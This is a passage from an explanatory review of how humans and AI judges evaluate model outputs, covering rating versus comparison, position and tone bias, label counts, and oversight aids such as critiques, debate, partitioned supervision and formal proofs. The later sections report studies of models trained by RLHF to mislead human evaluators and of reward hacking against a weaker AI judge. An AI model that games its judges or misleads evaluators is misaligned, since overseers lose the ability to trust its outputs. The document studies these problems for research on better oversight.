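The researchers converted each expert's ratings into a ranking before correlating them, so differences in how harshly the experts rated can't explain the lower agreement for ratings. The lower agreement may be partly due to how the experts used the scale. One gave a 1 or a 5 in 81% of ratings, which leaves many paintings tied, and a ranking with that many ties can't closely match anyone else's.

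The comparisons took about 15 times as long as the ratings. Nine experts rating the paintings would produce an order about as reliable as the one from five experts comparing them, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The ratings would take roughly four hours per category instead of 36. Zhao and colleagues deliberately collected a dense set of comparisons, so a smaller set might have done nearly as well.

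These figures show that experts agree more when they compare paintings, but not that they judge them more accurately. The standard in the first row is the panel's own consensus, and even the high, medium and low groups came from a discussion among experts.

Model judges also seem to agree more when they compare. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) had two language models, Gemma and Qwen, assess AI-written advice for people who had described their problems on Reddit. The models judged how close each reply's approach was to that of a human-written reply, for example in how far it comforted or challenged the reader. When they scored the replies separately, they agreed 75% of the time on which of two AI replies was closer to the human one. When they assessed the difference from the human reply directly, they agreed 88% of the time. Higher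 agreement may not mean higher accuracy, because the two models may make the same mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also checked the models' ratings of advice quality against people's rankings, and the ratings matched the majority on 72% to 73% of pairs.

Comparing can produce more agreement than rating, but people who compare don't always agree. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge how well captions matched images. On average, comparing was faster than rating and produced more agreement. But in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other only 56% of the time, when chance would have given 50%.

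Comparisons may also need to be quick to be worth collecting. Xi, Capak and colleagues (*Comparative Separation*, 2026) studied how to test whether a classifier makes the same errors for two groups of people. With yes-or-no labels, they needed twice as many compared pairs as individually labelled items to detect a difference equally well.

### When a second answer is a distraction

Two judges may agree more when they compare answers because both notice the same irrelevant difference. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this with four models from the Llama and Qwen families, which are now several generations old. They recorded which of two chatbot answers a model preferred, rewrote the other to sound more assertive, elaborate or agreeable without changing its content, and had the model judge the pair again.

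The rewriting reversed the models' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect.

These flip rates measure how easily an irrelevant change can alter a judge's preference, not how often that preference is wrong. The questions were open-ended, so the original preference may have been mistaken. A useless judge that gave every answer nearly the same score would also rarely change its preference.

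Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 400 prompts whose formatting rules a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. When two answers followed all the rules equally well, the models gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. In direct comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties.

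In other pairs, one answer broke one to three of the rules. Both methods usually identified the better answer, especially when the worse one broke several rules. Making the worse answer more assertive hardly affected the accuracy of scores but sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, mostly when that answer broke only one or two rules. This is direct evidence that comparing answers can make a judge less accurate.

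In the earlier formula for surface features, comparing answers seems to have increased the weight these models gave to tone relative to quality. A second answer makes a difference in tone easy to notice, and that difference can decide the outcome when the answers are otherwise similar. A seven-point scale may be too coarse to register a difference in tone, but it will also miss small differences that matter.

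The task probably favoured scoring, because a judge can check three formatting rules in one answer without seeing another. People may also respond differently from these models.

### Preference for the answer shown first

A judge may also favour an answer because of its position in the pair. Tripathi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT models out of their tests partly because those models had a strong position bias. They showed the remaining judges each pair in both orders and combined the results. Kumar and colleagues also averaged over both orders when their judges compared replies.

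Human experts may have the same tendency. Each expert in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the painting labelled A in 53% to 70% of comparisons. If the researchers assigned the labels at random, every expert leaned towards A, some strongly.

The Bradley–Terry model can include this tendency as an extra term. Let g be the first answer's score minus the second's, and let c be the advantage of appearing first. Then

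P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + c)))

If the better answer is 0.5 ahead and c is 1, it wins 82% of the time when it appears first and 38% when it appears second. The average is 60%, close to the 62% that an unbiased judge would give. With a much stronger bias, where c is 3, the figures are 97% and 8%, and the average is 52%. The better answer still wins more than half the time, but developers need many more labels to detect the difference.

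Varying the order of the answers therefore removes the advantage of position from the final ranking, but loses some information. It can't cancel the effect of an answer's length or tone, which are the same in either position. If a developer always shows the new model's answers first, position bias becomes an advantage for that model, and collecting more labels won't remove it.

### What expertise changes

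People who compare computer programs can run them, which may reduce the advantage of expert knowledge. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts with more than five years' programming experience rejudged 470 comparisons that other people had made. They ran all the code and had ten minutes for each choice. One expert agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. An expert was about as likely to agree with an original voter as with the other expert. These figures don't measure how often any of them chose the program that worked correctly.

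People can prefer a program that doesn't work. *WebCraftBench* (2026) compares automated tests of web applications with human votes. In one pair, the human vote favoured a polished application that crashed when used for its main purpose over a plainer one that worked, even though six additional annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes. This is a single case, and the automated results matched the votes on 168 of 197 pairs. *SWE-IF* (2025) reports that, across 31 models, a combination of correctness and instruction following predicted people's preferences much better than either did alone. Preferences for code therefore seem to depend partly on whether it works.

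Long research reports are harder to judge because nobody can run them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, four of them with doctorates, read and ranked three AI-written reports on the same scientific question, which took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts agreed on only 55.0% of the resulting pairs when a tie counted as a separate answer. In many of the disagreements, one expert called a tie and the other preferred one of the reports, and treating those cases more leniently raised agreement to 82.9%.

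The experts also had different priorities. One mostly preferred reports that were relevant and complete, while another gave more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. Agreement was considerably higher when the researchers included only reports from three AI systems of clearly different quality. Agreement figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, since one study may have used easier pairs.

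Hwang and colleagues also compared experts' preferences with the scores of an automated judge. The preferences matched the scores on 65.0% of 60 pairs when the questions were in or near an expert's field, and on 57.3% of 75 pairs when the experts wrote questions about subjects they knew intimately. The researchers conclude that the judge resembles a fairly knowledgeable reader more than a specialist. If so, checking such a judge against less specialised readers would make it look better than it is. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size, and the researchers had to replace one of the AI systems in the specialist test.

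Experts still disagree over difficult cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) examined how people and models labelled texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that different models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on those the models labelled differently. Agreement among crowd workers was fairly low on both kinds of text, so their disagreements would have been a poor guide to which texts were hard.

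Training can matter more when judges have to notice something specific. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model wrote each reply in its default style, as a friend or as a therapist. Replies written as a friend more often endorsed the poster's interpretation of events or judgment of other people. Such endorsement can be appropriate, but it can also reinforce a mistaken view.

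Two annotators with clinical training and 94 members of the public assessed the replies. Both trained annotators marked some form of endorsement in 30 instances. A majority of the lay raters detected it in only 18 of these, although the instructions asked them to look for it. They also rated the friend's and therapist's replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so their helpfulness ratings would give a developer little reason to reduce endorsement.

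The lay raters saw all three replies to the same post but rated each one separately, so the study doesn't show which reply they would have picked in a direct comparison. The trained annotators are also an imperfect standard, since their chance-corrected agreement with each other about endorsement was 0.40. Agreement between the average lay rating and the annotators' average rating was 0.41.

Few of these studies measure whether the annotators were correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports that people preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of 57 pairs and judged the answers equally good in another 39. But a language model assigned the correctness scores, so the result measures agreement between people and the model.

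### How many labels are enough

Annotators often disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time overall, 73.9% when they had originally called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the remaining judgments may have been ties.

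Annotators also disagree about when to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of the disagreements between two people, one called a tie and the other picked an answer. When both picked an answer, they agreed fairly well.

Random variation averages out if developers collect enough labels. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives an estimate of how many they need to detect a preference between two models. Let p be the probability that an annotator prefers model B's answer, leaving out ties, and let δ = p − 0.5. Then the number of choices is

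n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. The 2.63 comes from adding the corresponding cut-offs on the normal distribution, 1.96 and 1.28, squaring the sum, and multiplying by 0.25, the variance of a 50/50 choice.

| Choices that favour model B | Choices needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 75% | 42 |

Halving δ quadruples the number of labels required. Lee found that 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 votes in Chatbot Arena were split 60–40 or more evenly. The figure was 41% for the code comparisons in *BigCodeArena*. A study that finds no preference may therefore have had too few labels to detect a difference between the models.

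Lee also proves that developers gain little by concentrating their labels on certain kinds of prompt if the difference between the models is spread thinly over all prompts. Choosing the prompts more carefully can help. Differences between models were easier to detect on MT-Bench, a curated set of questions, because it had less variation between prompts than Chatbot Arena.

However, developers can use the formula only to find out whether annotators have a preference. If 56% of choices favour the worse model because its answers are longer, 731 choices will usually be enough to detect that preference too.

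Suppose the better answer also looks better in 70% of pairs, and each annotator independently chooses it with probability 0.7. In the other 30%, the worse answer looks better, and each annotator chooses the better one with probability 0.35. The developer uses the majority's choice as the label.

| Annotators per pair | Correct labels when the better answer looks better | Correct labels when the worse answer looks better | Correct labels overall |
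|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 84% | 24% | 66% |
| 25 | 98% | 6% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Extra annotators help at first because they remove noise from the pairs that people tend to judge correctly. They also make the labels on misleading pairs worse, and with 25 annotators the majority is almost always wrong about those pairs.

### How training changes what labels are worth

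The limit of 70% depends on how often the better answer also looks better, and training can change that. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Fifty of its answers are long, and 35 of those are correct. The other 50 are short, and 25 of those are correct. If a judge compares a long answer with a short one and only one is correct, a judge who always picks the longer answer will be right 70% of the time.

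Suppose the developer now trains the model to win comparisons. Some judges recognise correct answers even when they are short, so the model gains more by lengthening wrong ones. It lengthens 20 of the 25 wrong short answers and five of the 25 correct ones. That leaves 75 long answers, 40 of them correct, and 25 short answers, 20 of them correct. The judge who picks the longer answer is now right only 22% of the time.

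The model still answers 60 questions correctly and the judge still uses the same rule, but length has become a misleading sign because the developer rewarded it. Labels collected before training show which of the old answers people preferred, but they are a poor guide to the new ones. New labels would reflect the new answers, though annotators who still prefer longer answers would repeat the mistake.

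Kumar and colleagues looked for a similar effect by having Gemma choose the best of up to 64 replies from an unchanged model and having Qwen score the chosen replies. With 64 candidates, Qwen's scores for quality improved only 56% as much as Gemma's, and its scores for closeness to the human reply's approach improved 28% as much. The gap between the judges widened as Gemma chose from more candidates.

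Some loss is normal, since the highest score is usually partly luck. The loss was also much smaller when Kumar and colleagues trained a model on Gemma's quality ratings. Gemma's average rating rose from 5.10 to 5.48 out of 7, and Qwen's rose from 5.05 to 5.46. Optimising for one judge can therefore also improve another judge's ratings. But comparing the two judges' ratings can't reveal an error that both make.

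Researchers can test the effect on people with questions whose answers are known. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a reading task and a programming task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

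Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task. People judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and nobody saw the same question twice. For the reading task, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on people's choices in Chatbot Arena, and a specific one, trained on people's evaluations of similar answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed two simple tests, because the students mostly relied on simple tests when they checked code.

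| Task and reward | People's error rate before training | People's error rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. People also accepted wrong outputs much more often. With the specific reward model, for example, the share of wrong reading answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. People judged each output on its own, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparing outputs would have reduced or increased these errors.

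Later work cast serious doubt on how far the result applies to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially likely to reward the wrong behaviour. In the reading task, for instance, the software cut most passages so short that the model could not have found the answer. When Chandna and colleagues fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original team disputes that the setup was flawed.

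The corrected experiment did not include human evaluators, so nobody knows how their error rates would have changed. The original rates come from people judging models trained under unusual conditions, so they are weak evidence of how much harder normal training makes outputs to judge. Developers can measure this effect in their own models by having annotators judge outputs on tasks with checkable answers before and after each round of training. If the annotators' accuracy falls while their agreement stays high, they are probably relying on a feature of the outputs that training has made less informative.

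## Experiments that give judges help: critiques, debate and divided tasks

One approach to errors that all annotators make is to change what they have to decide, since hiring more annotators doesn't correct such errors. Someone who can't tell whether a long program works may still be able to check a claim that it crashes when the input is empty. Researchers call such methods scalable oversight because they are meant to let people supervise AI work they could not evaluate unaided.

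### Testing help against known answers

In most experiments on these methods, judges who lack some knowledge, or can't see some information, answer questions with and without help. For example, people with no medical training might answer questions about surgery. The researchers then score the judges' answers against ones that experts know to be correct.

The design works only where somebody knows the answer. A method that helps novices answer surgical questions as well as surgeons do may not help surgeons with questions that no surgeon can answer.

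The results also depend on the baseline. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer the researchers assign, and that answer is wrong half the time. Judges who always believe this adviser score 50%, so it is an easy baseline to beat. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it would give anyway. If that answer is right 75% of the time, judges can score 75% by always agreeing, so a useful method has to score above 75%.

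A person and an AI may score higher together than either does alone without the person evaluating any of the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives about 60 correct answers. The AI gets 75 right and is equally accurate on all kinds of question. If the person answers the 20 questions they know and copies the AI on the other 80, they will get about 80 right.

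Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this strategy partly explains an encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a chatbot outperformed both unaided people and the chatbot. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right, though they may have talked longer about harder questions. If copying explains the result, the advantage will disappear once the AI knows everything the person knows.

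### Critiques and quoted evidence

A written critique points to a possible mistake, so the judge can check one claim instead of the whole answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that in earlier studies, AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

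Their own experiment used AI models as judges. A strong model solved 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles and argued for each solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge received only the argument for the solution. The researchers measured accuracy by giving equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

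The critic raised the judge's score by between 7 and 16 points in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models and had no clear effect in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions less often. Rebuttals added almost nothing, since judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases.

Critiques helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic seems to have made the judge less careful. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic, it did so in only 16% to 31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Developers also need problems with known answers to find out whether a critic is better than the judge.

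*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help for human judges. Participants recruited online decided whether sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate. They could search the web, and an AI assistant also researched each sentence. The main comparison used 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about, and about 72 people received each kind of help.

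The assistant was right about only 60% of these sentences, while unaided people were right about 69%. When people saw the assistant's search results and the quotations it had selected, their accuracy rose to 73%. Also showing them its reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy further. People who saw all of this were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, compared with 71% for unaided people. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people. Quotations alone improved accuracy when the assistant was right and did not reduce it when the assistant was wrong.

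When people are given a quotation, they can check whether the source supports the sentence, whereas a verdict makes it easy to stop checking.

Jain and colleagues also divided the work between people and the AI. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority vote of unaided people replaced its ratings of the 280 uncertain sentences, and to 91.3% when the people voting saw the quotations. In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were unaided.

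### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

People who check an AI's work often know what it concluded before they start. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They then questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which they knew was usually but not always right, and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was correct for exactly three of the four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they could have scored by accepting every direct answer.

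Half of the participants first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and the gain in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But those who read the arguments did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, which is where oversight matters. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it rests on one question per person, so the result needs to be replicated.

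In the other experiment, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. The list may not have been very useful, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions would lead a novice in a helpful direction.

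After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. People may have become more confident whenever a source supported any part of the answer. Offering some participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

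The sources may also have misled people. If GPT-4 learned a common error from the web, people who searched the web might find the same error. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having other people research the same questions without seeing the AI's answers. Ten people did so here, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, but two others scored below 60%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the answers made people less accurate.

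### Debate

In a debate, two AI models defend different answers and criticise each other's arguments, and the judge decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They expected it to favour the truth because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose one model says a long proof is correct and the other says it fails at line 14. The judge then only has to decide whether line 14 follows from the lines before it. If the judge can do that, the debate has helped them judge a proof they couldn't check in full. Otherwise, the judge is comparing the two arguments by how convincing they sound.

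*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early results, which were mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long passages. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues removed this advantage in 2024, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters finding useful quotations.

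More recent experiments have measured people's accuracy before and after a debate.

| Questions and help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63% | 70% |
| COVID-19 claims, one assigned adviser | 61% | 60% |
| Science and technology, debate | 41% | 58% |
| Science and technology, one assigned adviser | 51% | 49% |

The COVID-19 figures come from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Sixty-eight people, half of whom doubted the scientific consensus on COVID-19, judged claims about subjects such as how well cloth masks work. They took part in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a single adviser. GPT-4o supplied arguments with citations, and the judges could ask it questions.

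Much of debate's advantage over the single adviser came from the adviser misleading judges. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 49% kept their answer. Judges' seven-point improvement with debate is therefore a better measure of what debate added than the ten-point gap between the methods. Judges who doubted the consensus also improved by seven points with debate, but they improved by five with the adviser, so the difference between the methods could be chance for this group.

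Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions covered ten developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

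The rise from 41% to 58% was statistically significant. Guessing again on a two-option question can raise a score that starts below 50%, but not past 50%. The evidence that debate beats a single adviser is weaker. The debate group (about 90 people) finished at 58% and the adviser group (about 80) at 49%, and chance could explain a difference of that size in groups this small.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Among participants who read a debate on the question they were answering, 61% of final judgments were correct. This rose to 75% for judgments made with at least 85% confidence, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Combining votes from several people after the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not raise it further.

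AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which two AI advisers try to resolve their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this method improved results by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but made them slightly worse for stronger ones.

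Debate does not always help people either. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people did no better with opposing AI arguments and evidence than they did unaided, and significantly worse than with the search results and quotations alone. The biases that affect ordinary comparisons can also affect debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that speaking order and presentation shifted people's verdicts whichever side was right.

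Debate may be more useful during training, when a model has many opportunities to learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. Without a critic, the model won more approval as training went on while its answers became less accurate. When the researchers also trained the model to criticise solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the higher peak because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

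The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The limit solved that problem but left critics less room to explain complicated mistakes.

### Dividing a question among specialists

Some questions cross so many fields that no expert can answer them, though each expert may be able to rule out some answers. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such judgments.

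Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one option.

Suppose there are 400 questions with four options each. About 100 go to the right specialist, who says yes, and the other 300 get a no. If the AI is right 70% of the time, it is wrong on about 90 of those 300. The specialist is equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options, so the rejected option matches the AI's wrong answer in about 30 of those 90 cases. The AI therefore avoids the rejected option in about 270 of the 300 cases, or 90%.

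Let q be this proportion. The estimate of accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

which here is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 0.7. In effect, the formula counts each detected error three times, because two others go undetected.

This makes the estimate less precise than one based on correct answers. With 300 rejections, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 300 known answers. To match the precision of n known answers when each question has K options and the AI's accuracy is A, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections. They need nearly four times as many in this example, but 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. Yin and colleagues also show how to combine the rejections with the known answers from specialists who said yes.

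They tested the method on existing questions and used the answer keys to simulate the specialists. For medical abstracts, the estimate from rejections was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from a sample of correct labels. For financial reports from 16 industries, the figures were 26.6% and 21.7%. These tests support the mathematics but don't show how reliably real specialists would answer.

Specialists' mistakes could change the estimate a lot. In the example above, suppose specialists wrongly say no to 10 of the 100 questions whose answers lie in their own field. The AI will have answered about seven of these correctly, but the formula will treat them as errors. The estimate falls from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues suggest extending the method to handle biased, uncertain or overlapping judgments.

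The method needs a list of possible answers that includes the right one. It suits finding a software fault that must be in one of several components, where each engineer can rule out their own component. It is harder to apply to an open-ended question, such as what a set of experiments implies.

### Research without clear right answers

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing scalable oversight methods will work for the most difficult research judgments, such as whether evidence shows that a new AI model is safe. These methods usually divide a large judgment into smaller ones, but some of those may also be too hard for the judge. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable model. Experts could disagree about that even after reading a good critique.

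Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose ten studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If the studies all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-generated studies to share many assumptions, because the systems that produce them share training data and often the same internal parameters. One false step can settle a debate about a deductive argument, but a judge assessing safety has to weigh many uncertain findings and may not know how they are related.

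Scientists have often corrected such mistakes through later experiments. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. A dangerous AI system could cause harm before people corrected their mistake.

Oversight can still be useful without being right about everything. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task helps whenever the smaller judgments are easier than the original one. Judges may also be able to recognise a serious flaw in an argument they can't fully assess. Elasky and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a critic could point out a hidden assumption in a research proposal or an alternative explanation for an experiment's result. A reviewer who understands that objection has a reason to withhold approval.

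Researchers could also measure how well this works by testing it on completed research projects whose results the AI has not seen, as Bowkis and colleagues propose. If assisted reviewers accepted wrong conclusions in 15% of these projects, for instance, developers could allow for a similar error rate in new ones.

The reply is convincing for individual mistakes that a critic can find and explain, but less so for a verdict that an entire body of research shows a system to be safe. A critic that finds no flaw may have the same blind spots as the model that did the research. Completed projects are also ones that people managed to settle, so error rates measured on them may underestimate the error rates on problems that nobody can settle.

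### Proofs that a computer can check

People can check mathematical proofs without relying on a judge's preference. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the rules. The proof's length and tone don't affect the result.

AI companies now apply their models to famous open problems in mathematics. Liu and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 report of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If an AI also writes its proof in a formal language, people who can't follow the argument can rely on a computer to check it. Liu and colleagues note that evaluating scientific explanations and new hypotheses often takes more than checking a final answer.

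The computer checks only the statement it receives, so people still have to judge whether that statement matches what they meant. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program sorts lists, and writes that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and the computer will accept a correct proof that it does. The programmer also needed to state that the output contains the same items as the input.

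Mistakes can be harder to spot in advanced mathematics, where a short statement may depend on many definitions. Even ordinary symbols can mislead. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they can't be negative. A reader who doesn't know this could approve a formal statement that differs from the intended one.

Checking a statement is usually still much easier than checking a long proof. People can test the statement on simple cases whose answers they know. Two people can also write formal versions separately and have a computer check a proof that the versions are equivalent. If they aren't equivalent, the judges can examine a specific case where the versions differ. However, a proof of equivalence would not reveal a misunderstanding of the problem that both people shared.

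This approach works only for claims that someone can state formally. A programmer can formally specify what a sorting program should do, but nobody has a formal statement of everything people mean when they ask whether an AI model is safe to release.
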